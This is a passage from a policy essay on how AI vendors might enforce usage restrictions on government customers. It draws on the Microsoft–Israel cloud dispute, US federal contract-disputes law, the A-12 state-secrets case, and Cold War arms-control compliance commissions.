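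Google disputes that its customer has no rules to follow, saying that the ministries using Nimbus agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy. It has also said that the contract is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work involving weapons or intelligence. Both companies denied the October report's separate allegation that the contract helps them get around their legal obligations when a foreign court demands Israeli data.

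Google's statement and the report of the clause could both be accurate. A ministry can promise to follow the acceptable use policy while the contract bars the company from suspending service if the ministry breaks that promise. The parties haven't published the full contract, so outsiders can't check. If the report is accurate, Google or Amazon could have gathered the same evidence as Microsoft, reached the same conclusion, and still had to keep the service running during the dispute.

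A government has good reasons to want such a clause. Hospitals and tax offices also use Nimbus, and no country would want a foreign company to be able to cut off their service during a political campaign against that country. A contract could protect those services and still let the vendor suspend an intelligence archive, but Israel reportedly chose to protect every use.

The clause also weakens Microsoft's terms, although Microsoft never signed it, because a customer can respond to Microsoft's enforcement by moving to competitors that have promised not to enforce a red line. Globes reported that by May 2026, Israeli defence computing units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mostly with simple applications such as desktop software.

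### 2026

Microsoft kept investigating, and in the spring of 2026 it sent a team to Israel to examine how its local office had dealt with the defence ministry and whether that office had been honest with headquarters. Alon Haimovich, who ran Microsoft Israel, left in May along with several other managers. Globes reported that Microsoft France would run the office temporarily, but company sources denied this to Ynet. According to Globes, the investigators found that other military units had also used Microsoft's systems in ways the company considers violations.

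On May 7, shortly before the reports about Haimovich, the digital rights group EFF joined Amnesty and others in asking Microsoft to publish its findings. The summary Microsoft released in June is a few pages long. The company wrote that Covington's factual findings had not changed since September, and it did not mention the departures in Israel.

Microsoft promised five changes, several of which address the reasons the first review failed. It will review national security contracts more closely before signing them and recheck sensitive projects as circumstances change. Employees can now report suspected misuse anonymously through an internal portal. The company is also reviewing how it handles security clearances outside the United States. This may be the most important of the five changes, because an engineer with an Israeli clearance might know what a customer is storing but be legally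 unable to tell headquarters.

Two campaign groups, The Rights Forum and Ekō, nevertheless took the next allegation outside the company. On December 7 they asked the Dutch data protection authority to act against Microsoft over Al-Munasseq, an Israeli army app, according to Joop's *Israëlische apartheids-app voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse Microsoft-servers*. Palestinians need the app to request permission to travel for work, family visits or medical care. Permit holders must use a selfie and their phone's location to prove that they have returned to the West Bank. The groups say the app collects more personal data than it needs and shares the data with Israeli intelligence.

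Their evidence comes from a whistleblower, as i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026) also reports. Amnesty's technical staff examined it and confirmed that important parts of the app run on Microsoft's Dutch cloud services. The Dutch authority would apply European privacy law instead of Microsoft's terms of service. It can demand information from Microsoft and order it to stop processing the data, even if Microsoft thinks its customer has done nothing wrong.

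## Courts as the third party: the A-12 aircraft case

Microsoft could cut off Unit 8200 because it interpreted its own terms and ran the servers. A company that sells AI to a US agency under an ordinary federal contract usually has to keep the service running while it complains, and the first official to rule on the complaint works for the agency. The company can then go to a judge who is independent of both sides. But if the evidence is secret enough, the judge may refuse to rule for either side. That happened to the builders of the A-12, a stealth aircraft the US Navy cancelled in 1991.

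### The ordinary route

The Contract Disputes Act of 1978 covers most disagreements between federal agencies and their contractors. A vendor that thinks an agency has broken the contract sends a written claim to the contracting officer, the official who signs and manages the contract for the agency. The vendor has six years to file, and the officer's decision is final unless the vendor challenges it, according to SamSearch's *FAR 52.233-1—Disputes*. The vendor can appeal to a board of contract appeals, whose judges belong to the executive branch but don't answer to the contracting officer, or sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims against the government. Either one considers the dispute afresh.

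In its claim, a vendor can ask for money or for an interpretation of the contract, such as a ruling on whether "tracking" includes a single search of purchased location data.

Meanwhile, the standard disputes clause requires the vendor to "proceed diligently" with the work and to comply with the contracting officer's decision. Trope notes in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that private companies seldom put such a duty in their contracts with each other. According to Cohen Seglias' *Duty to Diligently Proceed with Performance*, judges generally treat a vendor that refuses the officer's directions as having abandoned or repudiated the contract. The disputed use therefore continues under the customer's reading of the red line until a board or court replaces that reading.

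The basic clause's wording might help a vendor, because it requires continued work only during disputes "arising under" the contract. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *33.213 Obligation to continue performance* defines these as claims for which another clause provides the relief the contractor wants, such as a price adjustment after the agency changes an order. Few contracts are likely to have a clause that compensates the vendor when the agency crosses a red line. The vendor could therefore argue that its claim merely "relates to" the contract and that it may stop work if the agency's breach is serious enough.

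An agency can close this gap by using a longer version of the clause. In June 2026 the council that writes the federal purchasing rules proposed making the longer version's duty the default (Hogan Lovells, *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules*, 2026). The proposal is part of a rewrite of the whole rulebook, which the council was still working on in September, according to Wiley Rein's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026). Agencies have been using interim texts, so a vendor has to check which version its contract contains.

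### Vendor terms that don't survive

A usage policy may let the vendor suspend a customer it suspects of a violation. In a federal purchase, that term conflicts with the disputes clause, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions—Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2023) ranks disputes terms above software licences.

GSA's *552.232-78 Commercial Supplier Agreements–Unenforceable Clauses* (2018) more explicitly bars a supplier from revoking, terminating or suspending the government's rights on its own unless the contract allows it. A supplier that thinks the agency has broken the agreement must file a claim and continue to perform. The clause also deletes any term that sends disputes to a forum other than the one federal law prescribes, and it bars binding arbitration unless agency guidance authorises it. It rules out injunctions against the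 government except where a statute explicitly provides for them. A supplier that wins might get money or a ruling on what the terms mean, but the court probably won't order the agency to stop.

The vendor also can't add a red line by updating its website after the sale. Both sides must agree to a change that significantly affects the government's rights.

The vendor keeps any right its agreement gives it to audit the customer's compliance, but it must pay for the audit. GSA seems to have had unpaid licence fees in mind, since the only consequence the clause mentions is an extra charge. Still, a vendor could try to use an audit to ask for records of a suspicious use. The "eyes off" procedures in GSA's March draft of its AI clause would have made this much harder.

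GSA's clause doesn't apply across the Pentagon, but the Pentagon's ordinary contracts contain the disputes clause too.

### Who pays for a mistake

Under the standard commercial terms, the agency may terminate the contract at any time for its own convenience if it pays for the work done and the reasonable costs of stopping. If it wrongly terminates for default, the contract treats the termination as one for convenience, so the mistake costs it fairly little. A vendor that wrongly stops work has defaulted and is liable for every remedy the law provides.

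Suppose an agency pays $20 million a year for a model, and the vendor stops work with a year left on the contract because it believes the agency has tracked Americans. The agency hires a rival for $26 million. If a judge later decides that the agency's searches weren't tracking, the vendor could owe the extra $6 million, on top of the $20 million in revenue it gave up. If the vendor had kept working and won in court, it would probably have received very little, because damages compensate for financial loss and a forbidden search costs the vendor almost nothing.

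A stoppage would also hurt the vendor's chances of winning other contracts. Trope points out that agencies record each contractor's performance at least once a year and consult those records when choosing suppliers. He thinks Google probably had no right to cancel its Project Maven contract when its employees demanded it. Google declined to seek further work on the project. This avoided a breach, but the existing contract continued until it ended.

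### Other transactions

Much of the Pentagon's AI work falls outside these rules. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made other transactions one of the default ways to buy software under the department's main software process, according to MITRE's *DoW Other Transactions*. Anthropic's 2025 agreement was an other transaction for a two-year prototype project. OpenAI didn't say what kind of contract it had signed when it announced its own deal.

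The Contract Disputes Act doesn't apply to other transactions, according to the Pentagon guide cited in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026). The two sides may copy the act's procedures into their agreement or write different ones, but they don't have to do either. In principle, a vendor could negotiate a right to suspend the service, or a rule that a disputed use stops during an investigation. It would have to get either term from a customer that has ordered its negotiators to obtain "any lawful use".

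An agreement with no terms for disputes would leave the vendor in a weak position because, according to Tillipman, the parties have only the termination rights and remedies they negotiated.

A developer that sells through a company like Palantir generally can't bring its own claim under the Contract Disputes Act, because its rights are in a private agreement with that company and it has no contract with the agency. Palantir would have to bring the claim against one of its most important customers.

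### Could a vendor terminate over a red line?

OpenAI says it could end its Pentagon agreement if the government violated the terms. Tillipman replies in Washington Technology that this depends on provisions OpenAI hasn't disclosed, including those on notice and cure. A notice provision requires the vendor to report the breach to the customer first, and a cure provision gives the customer time to fix it.

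A cure period works much better for a late payment than for surveillance. If an agency searches a city's location data on Monday, receives the vendor's notice on Wednesday and promises on Friday not to do it again, it may have cured the breach while keeping the list of names. If the vendor terminates anyway, and a court later finds that there was no violation or that the agency had fixed it, the vendor has broken the contract. An other transaction agreement could cap what the vendor would owe in that case, but only if the parties had negotiated a cap.

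Tillipman's larger objection is that termination comes too late, after the search is over, and also withdraws the model from everyone who was using it properly. She also doubts that the government would always allow a vendor to terminate. The Washington Post had reported that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that officials would use "government powers" to keep it until they had a replacement. A vendor whose model is easier to replace could probably leave without government resistance.

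### Twenty-three years over one aircraft

In 1988 the Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop the A-12 for a fixed price of $4.8 billion. By December 1990 the companies were almost two years behind schedule. They offered to absorb a $1.5 billion loss if the government would reimburse their costs under a new agreement, but the Pentagon had lost faith in the project. On January 7, 1991, the Navy's contracting officer, a rear admiral, terminated the contract for default.

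The companies had spent $3.88 billion by then and received $2.68 billion, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011). The Navy wanted about $1.35 billion back for work it had never accepted. The companies sued in the Court of Federal Claims to challenge the termination.

One of the companies' defences was that they fell behind because the government had not shared its "superior knowledge" of how to build stealth aircraft, which the Air Force had gained from the B-2 and the F-117A. Judges had held that an agency may not withhold information that is vital to the job and hard for the contractor to discover. To judge that defence, the court would have to examine some of the military's most closely guarded secrets.

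The government tried to make this possible by giving ten members of the companies' legal team access to secret material on both aircraft and clearing four of them for the most sensitive parts. In March 1993, a former Navy official answering questions under oath revealed secrets that neither side's lawyers were cleared to know. People circulated copies of the transcript and quoted it in public court filings for a month before security officials noticed. A second witness session in July led to more disclosures.

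The acting Air Force secretary had by then invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence from a court when disclosure would endanger national security. After the leaks, the Air Force told the judge that even innocuous questions had become too risky, and the judge ended the inquiry into superior knowledge. He thought both sides had enough evidence to argue the point persuasively, but wrote that any ruling "would be a sham" with so many decisive facts hidden.

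The courts then spent fifteen years disagreeing about what should follow.

| Year | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Court of Federal Claims | Treats the termination as one for convenience and awards the companies $1.2 billion |
| 1999 | Federal Circuit (the appeals court for contract cases) | Reverses |
| 2001 | Court of Federal Claims | Upholds the default termination after a six-week trial |
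| 2003 | Federal Circuit | Reverses on default, but agrees that state secrets block the superior-knowledge defence |
| 2007 | Court of Federal Claims | Finds the companies in default again |
| 2009 | Federal Circuit | Affirms |
| 2011 | Supreme Court | Sets the judgment aside, 9–0, and gives neither side relief on the blocked claims |

The government wanted the courts to enforce its claim while secrecy kept out the companies' defence. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court, thought it unrealistic to separate the claim from the defence. He relied on an 1876 case about a man who said President Lincoln had promised him $200 a month to spy on the Confederacy. The Court had refused to hear that claim because a trial would have exposed secret operations. The Court said it would likewise "leave the parties where they are" in the A-12 case.

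Government lawyers had suggested that leaving the parties where they stood meant leaving the companies in default, since the contracting officer had declared the default before anyone sued. The Court looked instead at who held the money and property, so the companies kept the $1.35 billion but didn't get the $1.2 billion. Scalia called the result "rough, very rough, equity".

The Supreme Court sent back the question of whether the government has to share highly classified knowledge with a contractor at all, so the case continued. The parties settled in 2014, after five trials and three appeals, according to the Department of Justice's *Government and Contractors Seek to End Long-Running “A-12” Litigation*. General Dynamics gave the Navy a credit on a destroyer, and Boeing, which had taken over McDonnell Douglas, provided three aircraft and a credit on another contract. The settlement was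 worth $400 million, or about 30 cents for each dollar the Navy had originally demanded.

### A red line on a classified network

When a court leaves the parties where they stand, it favours whoever holds the thing in dispute, even though this sounds neutral. In the A-12 case, the aircraft companies held the money. In a dispute over a red line, the agency would hold the installed model and the answers it had already produced.

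Suppose an analyst on a classified network uses a model to trace thousands of Americans through purchased location data, and someone tips off the vendor. If the vendor keeps working and sues, it has to prove that the searches took place. The logs are classified, and the head of the department it is accusing can invoke the state secrets privilege over them. If the judge accepts the claim, the lawsuit may go ahead without the logs, and the vendor would probably lose for lack of proof. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let a suit by three widows continue without the Air Force's report on the test flight that had killed their husbands.

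A vendor that stops work might do better. The government would then have to seek money from the vendor, either a refund or the extra cost of a replacement, and the vendor would argue in its defence that the agency broke the contract first. If secrecy prevented the court from judging that defence, the A-12 ruling suggests that neither side should be awarded anything, so the vendor would keep what the agency had already paid and owe nothing.

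It would be risky, though, because the A-12 companies had a different defence and the Court described its approach as a "last resort" for a narrow set of cases. The vendor would also need enough evidence outside the privilege to support its account. The A-12 companies had years of documents and witnesses from their own project, but an AI vendor that can't see its customer's prompts may have only the tip. A leaked log would probably still be classified.

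The outcome would also depend on the payment schedule. Suppose the agency pays $24 million a year and the vendor stops after three months. If the agency paid for the whole year in advance, the vendor would keep $18 million for the nine months it didn't work. If the agency paid at the end of each quarter, the vendor could lose the $6 million it had earned. The Supreme Court suggested that contractors could negotiate the timing of payments with this risk in mind.

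The Court thought that both sides of the A-12 contract "must have understood" that secrecy might keep judges from settling their disputes. A judge could easily apply the same reasoning to a company that agreed to put its model on a classified network. The Court also expected contractors to avoid frivolous defences because they want the next big contract, but that incentive would also discourage many well-founded claims.

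### When a court can hear secret evidence

The A-12 litigation also shows that courts can decide much of a dispute over a secret programme. Judges held long trials on whether the companies had defaulted, and according to the Justice Department, the courts had resolved most of the case before the settlement. Lawyers with clearances can read classified evidence, and judges can close filings and hearings to everyone else. The Supreme Court noted that if the government gives two reasons for terminating a contract and secrecy blocks the contractor's defence to only one, a court can still rule on the other.

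The secret information involved could be much easier to limit in a red-line case than in the A-12 case. A dispute about location searches might need only a few weeks of one agency's logs and testimony from the analyst who ran the queries. In the A-12 case, the superior-knowledge defence required the lawyers to explore everything the government knew about stealth, and both sides had reason to push their questions to the limit of what they were allowed to know. Even the government's objections gave information away, because it hinted that it had other stealth programmes when it kept invoking the privilege after opening its B-2 and F-117A files.

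A contractor can use this route only if its contract gives it a claim against the government and its lawyers can get clearances. The government must also agree that those lawyers need to see the logs, and it must leave enough evidence outside the privilege for a court to rule reliably. An agency has good reason to cooperate if its logs would clear it, and to invoke the privilege if they would embarrass it. The Supreme Court has warned against invoking the privilege lightly, but a judge may find it hard to second-guess a claim of military secrecy. A vendor can't bring a contract claim in the special court that reviews government surveillance in secret, and the two 2026 rulings on Anthropic don't help because they concerned exclusion rather than breach.

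Clearances also create a practical difficulty. The vendor's lawyers might read the logs and conclude that the case is hopeless, or very strong, but be unable to tell the executives who must decide whether to settle.

A vendor could avoid most of these problems by asking the court only to interpret the contract. If the vendor and the agency openly disagree about whether a particular search of purchased data counts as tracking, a judge may be able to decide from the contract and the negotiations without seeing any prompts. A ruling for the vendor would bind the agency's lawyers the next time an analyst asked them about such a search, but the vendor would still have no way of knowing whether the analyst had asked.

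## Commissions made up of the parties: SALT, INF and New START

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a harder version of the A-12 problem. Each had promised to limit its nuclear weapons, but both guarded the evidence closely, and neither would have let a judge decide whether it had kept its word. From 1972 they used consultative commissions, standing bodies of the parties' own delegates who discuss compliance and decide only by agreement.

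### How a consultative commission works

The first was the Standing Consultative Commission, which oversaw two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Under the U.S. and Soviet governments' *Memorandum of Understanding* (1972), each side sent a commissioner, a deputy and whatever staff it thought necessary. The commission met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session.

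Either commissioner could also raise any compliance question, but he needed approval from home first. A Pentagon paper attached to the White House memo *SALT Compliance* (Connor, 1976) describes the American procedure. Intelligence analysts reported anything odd, a working group from several departments judged whether it might break an agreement, and the president decided whether to raise it. The Soviet side seems to have worked much the same way. Sidney Graybeal, the first US commissioner, believed the answers he received came from the Politburo.

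The Standing Consultative Commission's regulations barred either side from publishing the proceedings unless both commissioners agreed. Graybeal and his successor, Robert Buchheim, defended this rule in a secret hearing, later declassified as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Confidentiality let a government ask about a strange building without newspapers announcing a violation. Buchheim said the Soviets would put up with almost any accusation in private, even the word "cheating", but did "not take well to it out in the street".

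The commission's privacy caused a problem at home, because people tend to believe a specific charge over a general assurance. Senator Edmund Muskie complained that the public heard detailed accusations of cheating but was told only in general terms that the commission had resolved everything.

The commission's task was to "consider" questions of compliance, and each side decided what information to give. The commission didn't vote, since a vote between two parties would only show that they disagreed. It therefore couldn't rule that a party had violated the treaty or order it to stop. When talks failed, the accuser could raise the matter with ministers or heads of government, make the charge public, refuse to sign further agreements, take countermeasures or leave the treaty. The disputed activity continued until the accuser did one of these things and the other side gave way.

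The delegates spent only a small part of their time on compliance disputes and most of it on practical rules, such as how to dismantle a launcher so thoroughly that rebuilding it would take as long as building a new one. Ambassadors could have relayed complaints, but they would have struggled to write those rules.

### Silo covers and other ambiguities

The Interim Agreement banned "deliberate concealment measures" that kept the other side from using its satellites and other sensors to check compliance. In 1973, American crews strengthening Minuteman missile silos began covering them with prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet, nearly four times the size of the largest earlier ones. Between four and twelve shelters were up at any time. The Soviets objected, first through diplomats and from January 1975 in the commission. The Americans replied that the shelters protected the work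 from the weather.

The Soviets didn't have to reveal any intelligence to make this complaint, because the United States admitted that the shelters existed. The two sides disagreed about whether a shelter meant to keep rain off fresh concrete counted as "deliberate" concealment if it also hid the silo. In 1977 the United States cut the shelters to about half their size while insisting that it had always complied. The Soviets said the smaller ones still blocked their view. The Americans finally stopped using them in May 1979, during negotiations for the SALT II treaty, which banned covers that impede verification. The commission had achieved a partial compromise, and the treaty negotiators resolved the rest of the dispute six years after the first complaint.

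In 1973 the United States noticed a new type of silo under construction at Soviet missile bases, and estimated that there might eventually be about 150 of them. If they were for missiles, they broke the freeze on launchers. The Soviets said they were launch-control centres. The United States didn't accept this explanation until its own intelligence supported it, and closed the matter in 1977. In the earlier formula, p had fallen below the American threshold. A commission can change p by adding information, but it can't change how much either side fears a missed violation.

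A case from 1975 looks less innocent. The ABM Treaty forbade testing air defence radars against long-range missiles, and the United States had picked up signals like those of the SA-5, a Soviet air defence system, during missile tests. Its delegates told the Soviets only that information "indicated" such a use. An accuser needs to show its evidence mainly when it has to convince someone other than the accused. Here the Soviets knew what their own radar had been doing, so the delegates didn't have to explain how the United States had detected the signals.

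The Soviets denied any forbidden test and indicated that they had used the radar as a measuring instrument on the test range. The United States had announced in 1972 that it considered such uses exempt. But it detected no more suspicious activity after late February 1975, within weeks of raising the issue, and it closed the case that spring. The two sides never agreed on whether there had been a violation.

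The commission also dealt with one clear breach. The Soviet Union had to dismantle old launchers within four months of new missile submarines going to sea, and by early 1976 it had missed the deadline for 41 of them. The Americans were preparing to complain when the Soviets admitted the delay themselves. The Soviets promised to finish by June 1 and not to begin sea trials of more replacement submarines before then. The State Department later reported that they had met both conditions, although the columnist Jack Anderson wrote that the work took until October. Graybeal called the missed deadline the only violation he knew of.

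The commission could do little for a party that had failed to get a limit into the text. In 1972 the Soviets refused to define a "heavy" missile, so the United States announced its own definition. The Soviets then deployed the SS-19, which had about 50% more volume than the missile it replaced, and pointed out that they had never agreed to the American definition. Buchheim told the senators that such statements are "not legally binding". A vendor would be in a similar position if it published its own reading of a contract after the agency had refused to include that reading in the text.

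The Soviets raised roughly as many complaints as they received. Graybeal thought only the one about silo covers was real. Another concerned 177 launchers for obsolete American missiles, most of which the government had already sold. His team answered with records and photographs. He suspected the Soviets had raised it partly to "keep the scorecard even".

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983 an American satellite detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country could help run a nationwide missile defence. This one was more than 450 miles from the nearest border and pointed northeast across Soviet territory.

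The dispute went to the commission that year. *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985) describes the exchange, drawing on a leaked secret report. General Richard Ellis, the US commissioner, asked the Soviets to halt construction until the two sides had resolved the matter. His counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, refused, called the charge "groundless" and said the radar would track spacecraft. Ellis answered that the radar couldn't follow the launch or landing of Soviet manned spacecraft from that location and angle. It also closely resembled other radars that the Soviets had identified as early-warning radars.

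Ellis could make this argument without giving away much. The Soviets knew that American satellites could see a building of that size, and they could check the rest on a map. The commission was useful here because it produced a specific Soviet explanation that American analysts could test, but it could not make the Soviets abandon an explanation that failed.

In an internal note of December 1986, published by the National Security Archive, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty. He added that the Americans disputed the "numerous explanations" about space they had received. If his superiors agreed with him, the commission couldn't record a violation even though the two governments by then agreed on both the facts and the rule.

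Moscow made counter-charges about two large new American radars outside US territory, one in service at Thule in Greenland and the other under construction at Fylingdales in England. Washington said that it was modernising radars already there. In a paper of November 1987, the National Security Archive's *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, senior Soviet officials discussed halting work at Krasnoyarsk if the United States halted work at Fylingdales. As a last resort, they would dismantle the Krasnoyarsk equipment if both countries promised to stay in the treaty for ten years. They had reason to want that promise because the Reagan administration was by then claiming that the treaty's text allowed tests of space-based defences. They proposed to leave the other American accusations to the commission and keep them off the agenda of the coming summit.

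Many American officials had also lost faith in the commission. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, called it "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities" and added, "The problem is violations." The Los Angeles Times article that quoted him, *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, reported considerable support in the administration for scrapping the commission. Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that the administration had itself weakened the commission by playing down its role, and that public charges of cheating made it harder to hold useful talks there.

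Pressure from outside the commission ended the dispute. In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), the U.S. government said it could conclude no new agreements on strategic or space weapons while the radar existed. It also threatened to declare a material breach, which could have led to the end of the treaty. The two foreign ministers took up the matter in September, and experts met in Geneva on October 31. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* (1988) records that the American side opened by saying the meeting was not an extension of the commission.

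The Soviet experts said the radar would need about three years of changes before it could give early warning, and they offered to make it part of an international space centre. The Americans wanted the transmitter and receiver buildings destroyed, including the foundations. A year later, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation" of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He said the leadership had taken four years to "sort out matters with this station".

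### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its Special Verification Commission had to meet whenever a party asked. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia calls the 9M729. In 2016 the United States called a meeting of the commission, the first in 13 years, according to *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes* (Reif, 2016). Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also sent delegations to the meeting, held in Geneva that November.

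The evidence was much harder to show than at Krasnoyarsk, because a photograph of a missile doesn't reveal how far it can fly. The United States presumably relied on data from test flights, and publishing them would have shown Russia what American sensors could detect. Its public report for 2017 listed the kinds of information it had given Russia but left out the details, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017). Russia could compare the American claims with its own test records, but everyone else had to decide which government to believe.

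Russia said the missile's range did not exceed 500 kilometres. It also accused the United States of violations, in particular by building a missile defence site in Romania whose launchers, it said, could fire banned cruise missiles. NATO sided with the United States and declared it in compliance.

A 2018 opinion piece in The Moscow Times responded to Russia's claim about its missile's range with "OK, show that", and suggested that the commission work out how Russia could do so. Technical delegates would have been better suited to this than ambassadors, because they could have agreed on what to measure and how to protect other secrets. But if the missile did fly farther than 500 kilometres, Russia had nothing to gain from a convincing test.

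Before the next session, in December 2017, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that new American allegations could "derail" the talks, according to RFE/RL (2017). Neither side changed its position when the commission met. Russia had reportedly begun to deploy the missile by early 2017, so each month without a decision favoured Russia. The United States, which had gained very little from the commission beyond a guaranteed hearing, left the treaty in 2019.

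### New START's empty table

The New START treaty of 2010 limited long-range nuclear weapons and let each side inspect the other's bases. Its Bilateral Consultative Commission handled the practical problems. By February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, and the commission had met 19 times.

The United States and Russia agreed to pause New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States announced in August 2022 that it intended to inspect a Russian site, Russia closed its sites to inspectors the next day, arguing that its own inspectors couldn't get equal access to American sites. Russia announced the refusal itself, so nobody needed secret evidence this time. Equal access is also the kind of practical problem that such commissions usually handle well.

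The two sides arranged to meet in Cairo that November. The commission had last met in Geneva in October 2021, but Russia no longer considered Switzerland neutral, according to Bloomberg (2022). Russia called off the session a day in advance because of a decision "at the political level", as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* reports. It later refused to set a new date, citing American policy on the war in Ukraine. Washington responded that it could no longer certify Russian compliance, and Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023. The commission did not meet again before the treaty expired in February 2026.

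These treaties gave either side the right to demand a meeting, which ordinary diplomacy doesn't guarantee. The Cairo episode shows that this right is of little use when the other delegation doesn't attend.

### Can a commission handle a deliberate breach?

Perle thought these commissions could clear up honest misunderstandings but were useless against cheating. The rival view is that they work as long as both governments want the treaty. Graybeal leaned that way in 1979, when he predicted that the Soviets would try hard to keep compliance disputes from undermining SALT as long as they thought it served their interests. *How the war in Ukraine hinders US-Russian nuclear arms control* (Pifer, 2023) likewise traces the troubles of New START's commission to the war and the mistrust it caused.

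| Dispute | What backing down required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Silo covers | Working with smaller shelters, then none | Partial compromise in the commission, full one in SALT II |
| SA-5 radar | Keeping one type of radar out of missile tests | Activity stopped within weeks |
| Late dismantling | A few months of work | Soviets admitted the delay and promised a date |
| Krasnoyarsk | Demolishing an enormous radar | Foreign ministers took over; admission after six years |
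| 9M729 | Giving up a missile already in the field | United States left the treaty |
| New START inspections | Admitting inspectors during the war in Ukraine | Commission never met again |

The late dismantling counts against Perle's view, since the Soviets knew they had missed a deadline and the commission still got a date and a useful concession. The SA-5 tests may also have been deliberate, and they stopped. Krasnoyarsk is evidence against the rival view. The Soviets wanted the ABM Treaty enough to offer to dismantle the radar's equipment in return for ten more years of it, yet they stuck to a false explanation in the commission. The 9M729 case doesn't help to choose between the two views, because if Russia was cheating, it may also have stopped caring whether the treaty survived.

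How hard it was to back down fits the six disputes better than either view, though six is a small number. The Soviets could stop using a radar in missile tests and say nothing more about it, but they couldn't quietly remove the one at Krasnoyarsk, and demolishing it would have shown everyone that the Americans had been right. A commission gives governments a private way to correct mistakes that are easy to back down from. Harder ones take outside pressure, which Washington could apply in 1988 because Moscow wanted new agreements. Judging by New START, a commission also works only if both governments still want to be seen talking to each other.

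A commission of vendor and agency staff, perhaps built on the Pentagon's planned working group with AI labs, could borrow much from this model. People with clearances could meet in private, ask about a strange pattern of queries without making a public accusation, and agree in advance on what counts as a search. The agency could bring its own complaints about refused prompts. The main obstacle is that Washington and Moscow could hurt each other about equally, while a vendor that presses a complaint risks its federal business and the agency risks losing only one of several suppliers. The vendor also has no independent means of checking, such as a satellite. Ellis could reject the story about spacecraft because his government had seen the radar for itself, but a vendor whose model runs on a classified network would have to take the agency's word for what its analysts had asked.

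## Governments that interpret their own limits

While American delegates were accusing the Soviet Union of violating the ABM Treaty with its radar at Krasnoyarsk, US government lawyers were developing a looser reading of the treaty for the United States. An "any lawful use" clause similarly lets an agency interpret its own limits. Governments have claimed the authority to interpret their own limits on space weapons, phone records and trade, and have met very different kinds of resistance.

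### Space weapons and the ABM Treaty

President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", was a research programme for shooting down nuclear missiles, partly from space. Under Article V of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), neither side could "develop, test, or deploy" missile defences based in space. In 1985 the administration claimed that this ban covered only the kinds of technology that existed in 1972. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser and a former federal judge, wrote the supporting opinion.

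This "broad" reading starts from Article II, which defines a missile defence system as one that counters missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. If that list is the whole definition, Article V doesn't apply to lasers. Supporters found the rule for lasers in Agreed Statement D, one of the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) that accompany the treaty. It covers systems "based on other physical principles" that either side might create, and makes limits on them subject to discussion and agreement. Supporters argued that the two sides would not have planned to discuss limits on space lasers if Article V already banned them. The statement also refers only to the duty not to deploy, which seemed to leave development and testing unrestricted.

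Defenders of the narrow reading can answer each point. The word "currently" suggests that the list described the systems of 1972 and that the drafters expected it to change. A laser that destroys missiles also counters them in flight. Statement D still has a purpose, because Article V didn't forbid developing defences at fixed sites on land. Article III allowed a small number of launchers, interceptors and radars at those sites, and Statement D kept either side from installing lasers there before the two had agreed on limits.

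The narrow reading fits the text better. Under the broad one, a country could test a laser in space but not a rocket interceptor that did the same job. But the drafters left room for dispute, because Statement D never specifies what a country may do with a new system during the talks.

Sofaer had a better argument about the bargain itself. He insisted that the Soviets had never accepted American proposals to ban the development and testing of such space defences, the Los Angeles Times' *ABM Review Wrong on All Counts, Nunn Says* reports. If so, the United States was observing a limit that the Soviets hadn't agreed to. Senator Sam Nunn, the Democrat who led the opposition, conceded that Sofaer had found "some ambiguities" in the negotiating record. But by then the Soviets were pressing Washington to adopt the narrow reading, according to *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, which defends the broad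 one. That would have made it hard for Moscow to claim later that it was free to test space lasers itself.

Nunn could examine the record only because he and a few colleagues had spent months getting it from the administration. Officials had at first wanted senators to accept the new reading without seeing the evidence, according to an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1986). Nunn compared the broad reading with what most of the American negotiators thought they had agreed, what the Nixon administration told the Senate in 1972, and how both countries had behaved since. It matched none of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ABM Treaty Mischief Earns Reaganites Another Rap*. Sofaer admitted that his review of what the Senate had heard was "incomplete". Three of the treaty's negotiators found distortions and conjecture in a later part of his study.

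The dispute was about the Senate's role as well as history, because a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. If a president can adopt a new reading afterwards, the treaty in force may differ from the one the senators approved.

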